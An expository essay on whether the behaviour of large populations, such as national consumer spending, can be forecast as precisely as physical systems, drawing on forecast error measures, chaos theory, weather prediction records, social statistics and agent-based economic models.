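# Can the behaviour of large populations be predicted as precisely as physical systems?

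## What it means to predict a population or a physical system precisely

Forecasting means saying what will happen before it does. Astronomers publish accurate times for solar eclipses many years ahead. Meteorologists can forecast next week's weather well enough for most plans, with less confidence for each further day. Economists who estimate how much the people of a large country will spend next year usually come within a few per cent of the total, but the total itself changes by only about that much in a year.

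Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, trace the hope of predicting very large populations as precisely as physical systems back to at least Newton's time. They find that claims about it still contradict each other. Some researchers report accurate forecasts of film takings, epidemics and political conflicts, while others hold that expert forecasts do no better than chance. They attribute much of the contradiction to vague terms and to treating success on easy cases as evidence about hard ones.

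Consumer spending in the United States is a convenient test case because it adds up the decisions of more than 300 million people and the government's Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) measures it every month. According to BEA's *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026), spending rose by 0.3% in October, all of it due to higher prices. The yearly total is more than $20 trillion, so an error of one percentage point is over $200 billion. *Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), a review of the whole field, lists managers, public officials and investors among the people who base decisions on forecasts. A retailer ordering stock for next autumn, or a treasury budgeting for sales tax, needs to know how far to trust the forecast and whether a better one is possible.

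### Four targets of prediction

Predicting human behaviour can mean predicting one person's actions, a total across many people, the pattern that outcomes form, or the effect of an intervention. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at another.

Individual behaviour ranges from very regular to very hard to predict. *Prediction and explanation in social systems* (Hofman, Sharma and Watts, 2017) cites a study of the locations of 50,000 mobile phone users. Guessing that a user was at their most-visited location in any given hour would be right 70% of the time on average, with no other information about that user. The course of a life is much harder to predict. *Modeling Social Systems* (2025) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used the same data to predict how children's lives would turn out. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions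 were similar and only narrowly beat a simple baseline model.

An aggregate is a total or average over many people, such as national consumer spending. A forecaster can predict an aggregate accurately while being wrong about most of the people in it, as long as the errors offset one another. On Twitter, for example, one model explained only about a third of the variation in how far individual posts spread, but it matched the averages almost perfectly.

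A pattern is a general feature of the outcomes, such as the shape of a distribution in which many households spend modestly and a few spend a great deal. In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1974) used "pattern predictions" to mean statements about the general attributes of a structure that don't specify its individual elements. He thought economists could usually make only predictions of this kind, because the result of a market depends on how its members connect as well as on what each is like. Pattern predictions are still informative. Martin and colleagues point out that researchers can tune a simple model of contagion until it reproduces the whole distribution of how widely posts spread, but the match doesn't help predict which post will spread next.

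A finance ministry considering a tax rebate wants to know how much more people would spend with the rebate than without it, but it can only ever observe one of those two outcomes. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, use a medical example to show why ordinary predictive success does not answer this kind of question. A stay in hospital may be a good predictor of death among patients with heart failure, but nobody would try to save lives by ending hospital stays. Similarly, shops take on temporary staff before a busy season, so hiring figures could help to forecast sales, but that does not mean a law forcing shops to hire would bring in customers.

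Fernández-Loría (2025) argues in *Causal Inference Isn't Special* that forecasting and estimating causal effects are more alike than they look, because in both the analyst learns from cases with known outcomes and applies the lesson to cases without them. Hernán and colleagues call causal estimation "counterfactual prediction". In practice, the two tasks differ in how they can be checked. A forecaster can compare predicted spending for next year with the actual figure once it is known. An analyst with only historical records cannot measure the accuracy of a causal estimate from those records, however complete they are, because the estimate also rests on assumptions about what causes what. Random assignment removes much of the difficulty, but few governments can run an experiment on a whole economy.

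Hernán and colleagues add that the gap closes where the rules are known. A program that plays Go can work out the position after any move, and a program that drives a car can predict what happens if nobody brakes. This explains much of the prestige of physical prediction. The equations that give the path of a comet also give its path after a push, whereas a statistical model of past spending, however accurate, may not predict the effect of the rebate.

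### Forecasts, simulations and nowcasts

A simulation is a computation that steps a model of a system forward in time from a starting state. Weather services base forecasts on simulations of the atmosphere, but a forecaster can also work without one, for example by expecting next month's spending to equal this month's. Simulations can also serve purposes other than forecasting. *Modeling Social Systems* distinguishes models that explore possible connections, models that explain behaviour already observed and models that predict, and asks modellers to state which kind they have built. An economist may simulate an economy of artificial shoppers to think through scenarios, but the simulation yields a forecast only when the economist commits to a statement about real shoppers, with a quantity and a date.

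The timing of a forecast matters as much. An ex-ante forecast uses only what was known before the events began. Martin and colleagues contrast this with "peeking", where the forecaster watches the early part of a process and then predicts the rest. Predicting a film's total takings after its opening weekend is much easier than predicting them before release, but it is little help to anyone deciding which film to make. Using spending from January to August to forecast the total for that calendar year is peeking, but using this year's spending to forecast next year's is not, just as an astronomer isn't peeking by starting from where the planets are now.

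A nowcast is an estimate of the current value of something, made before the official figure appears. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) reported that on 25 November 2026 the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's nowcast for gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of the economy, was 2.9% annual growth for a quarter that still had five weeks to run. Nowcasts exist because official statistics arrive late, and the first official figures are also rough. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth for July to September at an annual rate of 3.4%, and its *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put it at 4.3%. The revision is only about 0.2% of the quarter's output, because annual rates magnify quarterly changes, but a forecast that matched either figure exactly would have missed the other by 0.9 percentage points. This makes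 a GDP forecast harder to check than an eclipse prediction, since there is no similar doubt about when an eclipse took place.

A forecast can give a single value or attach probabilities to several outcomes, as a weather service does with a chance of rain. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia collects both kinds from professional economists. In its *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), the panel put the risk of a fall in GDP that quarter at 13.3%, down from 25.1% in the previous survey, and spread its expectations for inflation over ten ranges. In one round of the survey, the Philadelphia Fed reported that 37 forecasters expected growth of 2.5% in 2026, 0.7 points more than the panel had expected three months earlier, but a single number like this does not show how unsure the forecasters were. No single outcome can show that a probability such as 13.3% was right,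 so a fair test needs many forecasts.

### Measuring the error

Suppose spending grew by 2% last year and a forecaster then issued forecasts for the next four years. The figures below are invented.

| Year | Actual growth | Forecast | Miss (points) | "Same growth as last year" | Miss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.8% | 0.8 | 2% | 1 |
| 2 | 3% | 2.4% | 0.6 | 1% | 2 |
| 3 | 2% | 2.0% | 0 | 3% | 1 |
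| 4 | 2% | 2.2% | 0.2 | 2% | 0 |

The mean absolute error is the average size of the misses, ignoring their direction. For the forecaster it is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0 + 0.2) ÷ 4, or 0.4 percentage points.

Skill compares a forecaster's average error with that of a baseline, a simple rule that any forecast ought to beat. If the forecaster misses by 0.4 points on average and the rule "same growth as last year" misses by 1 point, the forecaster's skill is 1 − 0.4 ÷ 1, or 60%. A skill of zero means the forecaster did only as well as the rule, and a negative skill means the forecaster did worse.

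The share of variance explained, written R², compares the forecaster with someone who always predicts the average outcome. The forecaster's squared errors add up to 0.64 + 0.36 + 0 + 0.04 = 1.04. The squared distances of the actual figures from their average of 2% add up to 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2. R² is therefore 1 − 1.04 ÷ 2, or 0.48. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who always predicts the average scores 0. Martin and colleagues prefer R² because it has no units, so they can compare a forecast of retweets with a forecast of, say, life outcomes. Mean absolute error, measured in dollars or retweets, doesn't allow that comparison.

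These measures can disagree sharply about the same forecast of consumer spending. Suppose spending is 100 this year and 102 next year. A forecast of no change misses by 2, which is an error of under 2%, or about 98% accuracy. A forecast of 104 is just as accurate, but its skill relative to the no-change forecast is zero. If spending grew by 2% every year for twenty years, forecasting no change each year would give an R² of about 0.97 on the yearly totals, because the totals climb steadily and each is close to the one before. The same forecasts would be wrong every year about growth, which is what people wanted to know.

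The effect is even stronger over a month. In BEA's October figures, spending after inflation changed by less than 0.1% from September, so a forecast of no change would have been almost exactly right.

A fairer test for spending is therefore to forecast its growth and compare that forecast with a baseline that already includes growth. *NABE Projects Moderate GDP Growth in 2026 & Slower Inflation* (Moeller, 2025) reports that in late 2025 a panel of the National Association for Business Economics expected spending to grow 2.0% in 2026, after 2.4% in 2025 and 2.8% in 2024. Repeating the 2025 figure would have given a forecast of 2.4%, so the panel's error and the naive rule's error can differ by at most 0.4 points. That difference is hardly visible when the errors are quoted as percentages of total spending.

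The choice of measure can reverse a judgement of how precise a prediction is. Hofman and colleagues applied one simple model to one data set on the spread of Twitter posts, and varied only choices that an analyst could defend. An analyst who scored how well the model sorted a subset of posts into successes and failures could have called the predictions "extremely accurate". One who used R² on all the posts would have reported that the model left 60% of the variance unexplained.

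### Ignorance and irreducible error

A forecast can miss for two reasons. The forecaster may have lacked data or used a poor model, in which case more effort would help. Or the outcome may have been partly a matter of chance, in which case some error would remain even with a perfect model and all knowable data. Hofman and colleagues illustrate the difference with Halley's Comet and a die. A good enough astronomer can predict when the comet will return, but even a perfect forecaster of a fair die can say only that each face has a one in six chance, and will still be wrong about most throws.

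Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, treat the upper limit of accuracy as worth estimating in its own right. If the best existing method falls far short of the limit, better methods and data are worth paying for, but if it is already close, further spending is a waste even when the accuracy is poor. They apply the same reasoning to how far ahead forecasts are made. If farmers need weather forecasts that are 80% accurate, and forecasts can be that accurate only up to ten days ahead, then research on monthly forecasts does not help farmers. Physical systems can have such limits too. Some are chaotic, meaning that tiny errors in the estimate of their starting state grow until the forecast is useless.

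Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, accept the distinction and deny that anyone can say where the line falls. They write the true outcome as *f\**(*x*) + *ε*, where *x* stands for every relevant fact, perfectly measured, *f\** for the true rule that connects those facts to the outcome, and *ε* for pure chance. An actual forecaster has an approximate rule and imperfect measurements. The total error then has four parts:

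- error from missing or badly measured inputs, such as household incomes that nobody recorded
- error from a badly measured outcome, such as a growth figure that BEA later revises, which misleads the forecaster who learns from it
- error from using the wrong rule
- chance, *ε*

Only the *ε* part of a forecast's error is irreducible, but a forecaster sees only the total error. On this view, researchers who call an outcome unpredictable have shown only that they could not predict it with their data and methods. Yan and Rahal give the example of epigenetic data (chemical marks that affect how genes work), which scientists have only recently been able to measure at scale. The size of *ε* also depends on the question. How somebody will vote is easier to predict for the next election than for three elections from now, and whether somebody will have a child is easier to predict than when.

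The objection is sound within limits, and it applies to both sceptics and optimists. Sceptics cannot cite the poor record of spending forecasts as proof that spending is inherently unpredictable, nor can optimists assume that the remaining error is ignorance that better data will remove. Martin and colleagues, who tried to measure the error from ignorance and from chance on Twitter, concede that some future data or method might beat theirs, but they still find the idea of a limit useful as a benchmark. The most informative evidence is probably how the error changes as data and models improve. If it keeps shrinking, it was at least partly due to ignorance. If it stays the same through several generations of better tools, it looks more like chance, though a new kind of data could always reduce it.

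Hayek's explanation of why economies are hard to predict does not fit neatly into either irreducible error or ignorance. He attributed the difficulty to missing information rather than inherent randomness. He said a computer could easily derive the predictions from all the particular facts, but those facts are scattered among millions of people and no observer can collect them all. For consumer spending, they include every household's plans and worries. The resulting error is irreducible if no forecaster could ever gather such facts, but it is ignorance, though expensive to reduce, if a bank with everyone's card records could gather enough of them.

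## How precisely physical systems can be predicted

The physical sciences have produced the most precise predictions ever made, but some physical events cannot be forecast. Whether a population could be as predictable as a physical system therefore depends on which physical system it is compared with.

### From one electron to an earthquake

Theory and measurement agree most closely on the magnetic strength of the electron, which behaves like a tiny magnet. *Measurement of the Electron Magnetic Moment* (2022) gives this strength, in standard units, as 1.00115965218059, with an uncertainty of 0.13 parts per trillion. The value calculated from the Standard Model, the main theory of elementary particles, agrees with the measurement to 1 part in a trillion. An equally accurate forecast of yearly consumer spending in the United States would miss by about $20.

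The experimenters did not see the predicted value or earlier measurements while they worked, so they could not steer towards the expected answer. Their result is precise enough to test the theory ten times more strictly than is now possible. That test must wait because experiments disagree about the value of the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of the electric force and is an input to the theory. However, the electron's magnetism never changes, so the physicists did not have to predict how anything would develop over time.

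Astronomers can predict the time of a solar eclipse ten years ahead to within seconds. Eclipses many centuries away are harder to predict, mainly because the Earth's rotation varies slightly and irregularly, which affects where the shadow will fall.

Astronomers can predict the paths of the planets for hundreds of thousands of years, according to *Chaos in the Solar System* (2000). Accurate prediction becomes impossible beyond a few tens of millions of years, as Laskar explains in *Is the Solar System Stable?* (2012), and planets may collide or leave the solar system within 5 billion years. For such long periods, Laskar ran 1,001 simulations from slightly different starting states, all compatible with what astronomers know, and described the range of outcomes statistically in *Chaotic diffusion in the Solar System* (2008). Some features stay predictable for longer than the orbits themselves.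 Precise calculations hold for about 40 million years, but researchers can use a 405,000-year cycle in the shape of the Earth's orbit to study older climates.

Turbulent flow, such as the water behind a moving boat, becomes unpredictable in detail much sooner. Lorenz notes in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963) that scientists often study only the statistics of turbulence, which tend to be regular even though the details are not. An engineer can estimate the average drag on a hull without predicting individual eddies. Such estimates resemble Hayek's "pattern predictions" about markets.

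Earthquakes are even harder to predict, and nobody has a reliable way to tell the date, place and size of a large one in advance. Seismologists instead estimate the chance that one will strike a region over the next few decades.

### What makes some predictions so precise

The electron experiment has almost ideal conditions for precise prediction. *Measured Lepton Magnetic Moments* (2025) describes a metal cavity about 14 millimetres in size that holds a single electron for months. The experimenters cool the electron to its lowest energy states, shield it from outside disturbances and repeat the measurement many times. All electrons are identical, so a result for one applies to all. The muon, a heavier relative of the electron, decays within a few millionths of a second, and physicists know its magnetism less precisely.

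Astronomers cannot isolate the planets or rerun the solar system, but to predict the planets' motion they can rely on a small number of large bodies, a well-tested law of gravity, very accurate position measurements and the near absence of friction in space. Small bodies make prediction harder. *Long-term influence of asteroids on planet longitudes and chaotic dynamics* (2017) reports that the motions of Ceres, Pallas and Vesta, the largest asteroids, become unpredictable about a thousand times faster than those of the planets, and these asteroids are heavy enough to pull on the planets noticeably.

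The laws behind the weather are also well known. Simulations solve equations for the motion of air, the conservation of mass, the flow of heat and the behaviour of gases. Forecasting is difficult because the weather has so many interacting parts, from continental winds down to gusts around a building, and no network of instruments can measure them all. But forecasters can test their methods often, by comparing yesterday's forecast with today's weather all over the world. Seismologists cannot observe the stresses in rock many kilometres down, and they have few chances to test their predictions because centuries can pass between large earthquakes on the same fault.

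All these fields have laws that do not change. Astronomers can use eighteenth-century observations of the planets to predict their positions in the twenty-second century, because gravity works the same way in both. An economist who estimates the relationship between income and spending from past decades cannot be sure that it will hold in future ones.

### Chaos and the horizon of a forecast

Even a system with simple, fixed laws can be impossible to predict far ahead. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed this in 1963 with three equations simplified from a model of a fluid that is warmer at the bottom than at the top. The equations contain no chance, so a given starting state always leads to the same future. When Lorenz solved them on a computer, almost none of the solutions ever repeated. All of them were unstable, meaning that slightly different starting states could lead to very different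 outcomes, which is known as chaos.

He also argued that a system must magnify small differences if its state always stays within some bounds, as the temperature of the air does, and it never settles into repetition. Over a long enough time, a bounded system must come back very close to a state it has been in before. If small differences stayed small, it would then follow nearly the same path as it did the first time, and would keep repeating itself. Forecasters can never measure the starting state exactly, so their forecasts of a system that magnifies small differences must eventually fail.

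How soon they fail depends on how fast errors grow. Suppose an error that starts at size *e* doubles every *D* days. After *t* days its size is *e* × 2^(*t*/*D*). If *E* is the largest error the user can tolerate, the forecast is useful until *e* × 2^(*t*/*D*) = *E*. Solving for *t* gives the horizon:

*t* = *D* × log₂(*E*/*e*)

The logarithm is the number of times the initial error must double to reach the tolerable error. If the error doubles every two days and starts at 1% of the tolerable error, it must grow 100-fold, which takes about 6.6 doublings, or 13 days.

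| Initial error, as a share of the tolerable error | Doublings | Horizon (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| 0.5% | 7.6 | 15.3 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| 0.01% | 13.3 | 26.6 |

Halving the initial error extends the forecast horizon by only two days, the time it takes for the error to double. To extend the horizon from 13 to 27 days, forecasters would have to make the initial error a hundred times smaller.

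The same arithmetic applies to the planets, but errors in predicting their motion take much longer to double. The asteroid study cites an estimate of about 10 million years for the planets' Lyapunov time, the time in which a small error grows by a factor of about 2.7. At that rate, an error doubles in about 7 million years.

The formula is only approximate for weather. *Climatic Predictability* (Lorenz, 1975) points out that errors grow more slowly as they become large, and stop growing when the forecast is no better than a realistic weather map picked at random. The doubling time is also uncertain. Lorenz reported estimates of two to four days from the global simulations of his time. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit of weather forecasting to a 1966 study led by the meteorologist Jule Charney. That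 study found a doubling time of five days. At that rate an error grows only about sevenfold in two weeks, so the estimate assumed a fairly large initial error.

### Why small errors may set a finite limit

Under the formula, forecasters who could keep halving the initial error could extend the horizon as far as they liked, though the effort required would rise rapidly. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that this is impossible for some fluids, which obey exact laws but which observers could not distinguish from systems governed partly by chance.

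Errors in small features of the atmosphere grow faster than errors in large ones. In his 1975 paper, Lorenz describes how errors in motions too small for a simulation to represent would reach their full size within a fraction of a day. After a day or so, they would have caused errors of about one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind in the larger weather systems. Those errors would then double every three days, as errors present from the start would. Even perfect measurements of the larger systems would not prevent these errors, so he concluded that there was an absolute limit of a few weeks on forecasting daily weather.

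*Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017), a lecture from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, shows how to calculate when there is a limit on how far ahead a flow can be predicted. Let *k* be the fineness of an eddy, so that doubling *k* halves the eddy's size, and let *E*(*k*) be the energy of motion at that size. The time an error needs to spread from eddies of one size to eddies twice as large is proportional to *k*^(−3/2) × *E*(*k*)^(−1/2). If the energy falls off as *k*^(−*p*), this time is proportional to *k*^((*p*−3)/2).

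In one well-known kind of turbulence, *p* is 5/3, and each halving of the eddy size multiplies the spreading time by about 0.63. Suppose errors take one day to spread from eddies 500 km across to eddies 1,000 km across. They then take 0.63 days to spread from 250 km to 500 km, 0.40 days from 125 km to 250 km, and so on. The total, 1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + ..., stays below about 2.7 days, however small the eddies where the error began. Measuring smaller and smaller eddies therefore extends the forecast by less each time. If *p* is 3 or more, each step takes at least as long as the one before, so the total has no upper limit and better measurement can extend the forecast indefinitely.

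The argument's relevance to the real atmosphere remains disputed. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to the 1969 model is that its equations describe flow in two dimensions, while its best-known results assume the 5/3 energy pattern. Small-scale errors may also matter less in practice than large-scale ones. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined sets of simulations of two winter storms, in which the initial errors were greatest at the longest wavelengths. They suggest that errors in the large-scale weather may often be the limiting factor in regional forecasts. If so, measuring large weather systems more accurately could still improve forecasts considerably.

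### The weather record

Around 1900, scientists proposed calculating the weather from the laws of physics, but the first real-time computer forecasts came only in 1954, in Stockholm. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015) found in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had gained about one day of skill per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. If errors double every two days, gaining one day requires cutting the initial error by about 30%. In practice, the gains also came from better simulations and better use of satellite data.

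Weather forecasters now run an ensemble, which is a set of simulations from slightly different starting states. The forecast is fairly reliable if the simulations stay close together, but not if they spread apart. Bauer and colleagues put the limit of prediction at hours to days for small-scale events, one to two weeks for dangerous weather, about a month for large weather patterns, and about a season for unusual conditions in the global circulation. In 2012, forecasts showed Hurricane Sandy's unusual path eight days ahead.

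*Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026) reports that the error in the European Centre's five-day forecasts of temperature about 1.5 km above the ground has fallen by 40% since 1985. Forecasts of temperature near the ground have improved less, by about 25% in 30 years. In 2025 the typical five-day error near the ground was 2.7°C in the American Midwest and 4.7°C in Siberia, or 47% and 67% of the typical departure from normal temperature. These errors correspond to an R² of roughly 0.78 and 0.55, measured against a forecast of normal temperature for the season. One of the most successful forecasting systems in physics therefore leaves a fifth to nearly half of the variation in these regions unexplained five days ahead.

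Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, report that the share of ECMWF's ensemble forecasts with a large temperature error fell from about 7% to 3% over 20 years. Forecasts of a tropical cyclone's position three days ahead are now typically off by slightly under 150 km.

Since 2025 the Centre has also issued forecasts from a machine-learned system, AIFS. It forecasts from patterns in past weather, without solving the equations of physics step by step. Haiden and Chevallier show in *Forecast performance 2025* that its errors are typically 5–15% smaller than those of the Centre's physics simulation in forecasts up to about two weeks ahead. It can forecast rain half a day to a day further ahead than the simulation with the same accuracy. AIFS predicts the paths of tropical cyclones better than the simulation but their strength worse, because it tends to make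 storms too weak. Haiden and colleagues found that the best machine-learned systems could forecast the large-scale flow about a third of a day further ahead than the physics simulation with the same accuracy. This lead tends to shrink unless developers retrain the systems on recent data.

Machine-learned weather models may be accurate partly because they ignore detail. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that these models lack the very fast growth of tiny errors seen in physics simulations. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four recent models spread errors to larger scales but similarly do not capture their rapid early growth. To find out why, Hassanzadeh and colleagues compared versions of Huawei's Pangu-Weather model. The version that forecasts in 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3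 days. The version with one-hour steps showed much more realistic error growth, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

They saw the same trade-off in a simplified artificial atmosphere whose equations they knew. Errors grew realistically in models trained on every detail, but these models' forecasts were about seven times worse than those of models trained only on the large-scale variables at longer intervals. The researchers attribute this to the coarse models learning the average effect of small motions on large ones without reproducing the rapid growth of small errors. The gain applies only to large-scale weather, since the coarse models cannot forecast the details they leave out.

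### Testing the two-week limit

The most direct challenge to the two-week limit came from Vonich and Hakim. They ran GraphCast, a machine-learned weather model from Google DeepMind, from 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. For each one, they repeatedly ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather over the following 14 days, and adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in measuring the atmosphere. Average error ten days ahead fell by 86%. In 61 cases where they adjusted the starting state to fit 32 days of weather, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and had detectable skill up to day 33.

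Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the starting states required knowing the weather that followed. The experiment could still be evidence that forecasts beyond two weeks are possible, because no starting state should have worked so well if small errors ruled them out. But the adjusted starting states might have been compensating for faults in GraphCast itself. When the researchers gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, its error four days ahead fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

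Vonich and Hakim's follow-up experiment, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), strengthens that doubt. This time they left the starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast to fit each period. Over ten days, adjusting the starting state cut the error by 79%, adjusting the model cut it by 76%, and adjusting both cut it by 80%. If either change can remove most of the error, success with one does not show where the error came from. Fitting a separate correction to the model for each day cut the error by 87%, but a correction that flexible may fit features specific to one ten-day period. Vonich and Hakim say these results make them less certain that their 30-day result reveals a longer natural limit.

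They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved forecasts from both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. With this rule, the new starting states alone reduced GraphCast's error by 31%, compared with 79% without the rule, and Pangu-Weather's by 21%, compared with 14%. Some of the improvement therefore carries over between models, but much less than the original result suggested, and it still depends on hindsight.

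Studies that start two nearly identical simulations of the same model and track how they diverge give lower estimates of the natural limit. Vonich and Hakim cite estimates of 17 days for the middle latitudes and more than 20 for the tropics. Another study they cite found that cutting today's initial errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. The limit may therefore be somewhat longer than two weeks, but no one has shown how to make daily forecasts that far ahead in real time.

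### Why climate averages are easier to project

In January, a forecaster can say with confidence that July will be warmer in Paris, but not whether it will rain there on 10 July. Chaos makes the order of daily weather unpredictable but has little effect on its average behaviour, because errors in daily forecasts can grow no larger than the normal range of the weather. The average depends on things that change slowly or lie outside the atmosphere, such as sunlight, ocean temperature and carbon dioxide concentration.

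Lorenz distinguished two kinds of climate prediction. The first is about how the climate will develop, for example whether the next decade will be warmer than this one. The second is about how the climate would differ under some condition, such as twice as much carbon dioxide, without predicting whether that condition will occur. An estimate of how much more people would spend with a tax rebate is similar to the second kind.

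Lorenz pointed out that averages of a system that never repeats must also become unpredictable eventually, though perhaps only after a much longer time. Seasonal forecasts rely on slow parts of the climate, particularly the tropical Pacific. Scientists can predict its surface temperature three to four months ahead. Seasonal forecasts are much less accurate without a strong signal from the Pacific. The European Centre's seasonal forecast missed the cold winter of 2024–25 in North America.

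A system can also have more than one stable climate, or stay in one for a long time and then switch to another without any outside cause. Lorenz noted that ice ages might be an example. Even an excellent record of the past few centuries would be a poor guide to the average after a switch. Lorenz thought it was hard to test whether a system could switch, because a simulation would have to run for a very long time.

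Global temperature has risen roughly as most climate models published since the 1970s projected. Many of the larger errors came from wrong assumptions about how much greenhouse gas people would emit. In 1988 the climate scientist James Hansen projected more warming than occurred, partly because he expected emissions of methane and certain refrigerant gases to grow faster than they did. Climate scientists can calculate the warming from a given amount of gas far more reliably than they can forecast how much gas people will release.

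## The case that a population can be predicted like a physical system

People who think populations can be predicted precisely argue in two ways. Some start from totals, such as the number of marriages in a year, which often stay steady even though nobody can say who will marry. Others propose simulating millions of individual people and firms and adding up what they do. Both groups compare populations with gases, tides and the weather, and few in either expect the precision of the electron experiment.

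### Steady totals

Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian astronomer and statistician, found regularities in nineteenth-century counts of births, deaths, marriages and crimes. In *Recherches sur le penchant au crime aux différens âges* (1831), he proposed to lay the foundations of a "social mechanics". MacTutor's *Adolphe Quetelet on crime* describes his study of French criminal court records from 1826 to 1831. The same crimes recurred about as often each year, and the courts imposed the same punishments in about the same proportions. Quetelet wrote that society paid for its prisons and scaffolds "with a terrifying regularity", and that each year's figures had confirmed his forecast.

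He thought the rates would stay the same as long as their causes did, but that they could change, and he wanted governments to reduce crime. The counts also varied by up to 10%, so they were less regular than his language suggests. A forecast of next year's consumer spending would be useless if it were off by 10%.

Quetelet summarised a population by its "average man". In a passage that Today in Science History reproduces, he compared the average man in a nation to the centre of gravity in a body. A physicist can calculate the path of a thrown hammer's centre of gravity without tracking the spin of its handle, and Quetelet hoped to study a nation through its average without tracking each citizen.

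Physicists later borrowed from social statistics. Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues (2026), in *Social Physics*, write that James Clerk Maxwell explicitly drew on the regularities of large populations when he developed the kinetic theory of gases. That theory explains a gas's pressure and temperature by the motion of its molecules. Nobody can follow every molecule in a balloon, but their average behaviour determines the pressure very precisely. Physics therefore gained some of its precision from a way of thinking about populations, but this does not prove that the method works as well on people, who differ from one another far more than molecules do.

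In *A System of Logic* (1843), the philosopher John Stuart Mill made a more cautious comparison, between the study of human behaviour and the prediction of tides. Astronomers could predict the planets' movements exactly because they knew all the causes that mattered. The Moon and the Sun cause the tides, but winds and the shape of the coast also affect them, so tide predictions were broadly right but often wrong in detail. Mill attributed these errors to the difficulty of establishing exact local patterns, not to any inherent obstacle. Tide tables are now accurate years ahead, except when storms push the water.

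Mill thought there could be a science of human nature like the science of tides, though far less exact than astronomy. Even a perfect theory of character would not give exact predictions about a person, because nobody ever has all the facts. But he thought a statement that is only probable about one person could be certain about the conduct of a mass of people. He acknowledged that society appears harder to study than an individual, because more causes act on it at once.

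The argument from totals runs as follows:

1. Some influences on behaviour, such as laws, wages and the age of the population, act on many people at once. Others, such as an illness or a quarrel, affect only a few.
2. In a large population, the effects of the influences that touch only a few people mostly cancel out.
3. The shared influences change slowly, or forecasters can measure how they change.
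4. Forecasters can therefore predict a total precisely even when they cannot predict the individuals.

The argument fails if people copy one another so much that their differences no longer cancel out, or if a shared influence changes without warning.

*Social Physics*, an October 2026 manifesto by 22 authors, makes a narrower claim than Quetelet did. It seeks regularities that hold under stated conditions, and mechanisms that explain them, rather than immutable laws of society. It asks researchers to say where a regularity applies and to check it in other settings, instead of calling it universal after studying one online platform. It also describes COVID-19 forecasts as conditional on what governments and the public would do, much as projections of global warming depend on future emissions.

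Kertész and colleagues are cautious partly because of the field's own mistakes. They list cases in which researchers treated a platform's users as representative of a whole nation, or overpredicted real trends by relying on search and social media data. They also point out that people, unlike planets, can change their behaviour when they learn of a prediction about themselves.

### Simulating the economy from below

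In *The economy needs agent-based modelling* (2009), J. Doyne Farmer, who trained as a physicist, and the economist Duncan Foley argued that governments were facing a financial crisis without an adequate model of the economy. Statistical models fitted to past data could forecast a few quarters ahead while conditions stayed much the same, but they failed when conditions changed greatly. The other main type of model assumed a perfect world and so ruled out such a crisis. Farmer and Foley wanted to build an agent-based model, which represents many separate people and firms and adds up what they do.

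Farmer developed the idea in his book *Making Sense of Chaos* (2024). He told the University of Chicago podcast Big Brains (2024) that conventional economic modelling is like modelling the weather from global averages of temperature, pressure and wind speed. Weather services divide the atmosphere into many small parts, and Farmer wants to do the same with the economy. A passage from the book that appears in an Econlib review describes a model with millions of artificial households that match the real population in age, education, race and consumption habits. The model also has tens of thousands of simulated firms, each representing a real one. Other researchers have begun to use language models to generate the behaviour of the people in such simulations.

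He also gives a mathematical reason for simulating. On the podcast Mindscape, he pointed out that the equations of fluid flow fit on one line, but nobody can solve them in general because they have chaotic solutions. Instead, a computer has to calculate the fluid's motion step by step. Economists who try to work out the best possible decision for every person have a similar problem, because their equations soon become unsolvable as they add more people. If the simulated people follow simple rules instead, a computer can handle millions of them.

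In one of Farmer's models, each simulated person copies the savings rate of whichever neighbour is spending the most. If people do not update their rates too often, the economy starts to rise and fall with no outside disturbance. Farmer argues that real business cycles can also arise from within the economy, and that irregular cycles of this kind must be chaotic.

The argument for simulation has these steps:

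1. The course of an economy results from what households, firms and banks do and how they affect one another.
2. Researchers can find out well enough what rules people and firms use to make decisions.
3. Good data can give the simulation a realistic starting state, and computers can now step millions of people and firms forward in time.
4. Weather forecasting shows that a simulation can give useful forecasts of a chaotic system, up to some horizon.
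5. Simulations can therefore give useful forecasts of an economy, up to some horizon, and estimates of what a policy would do.

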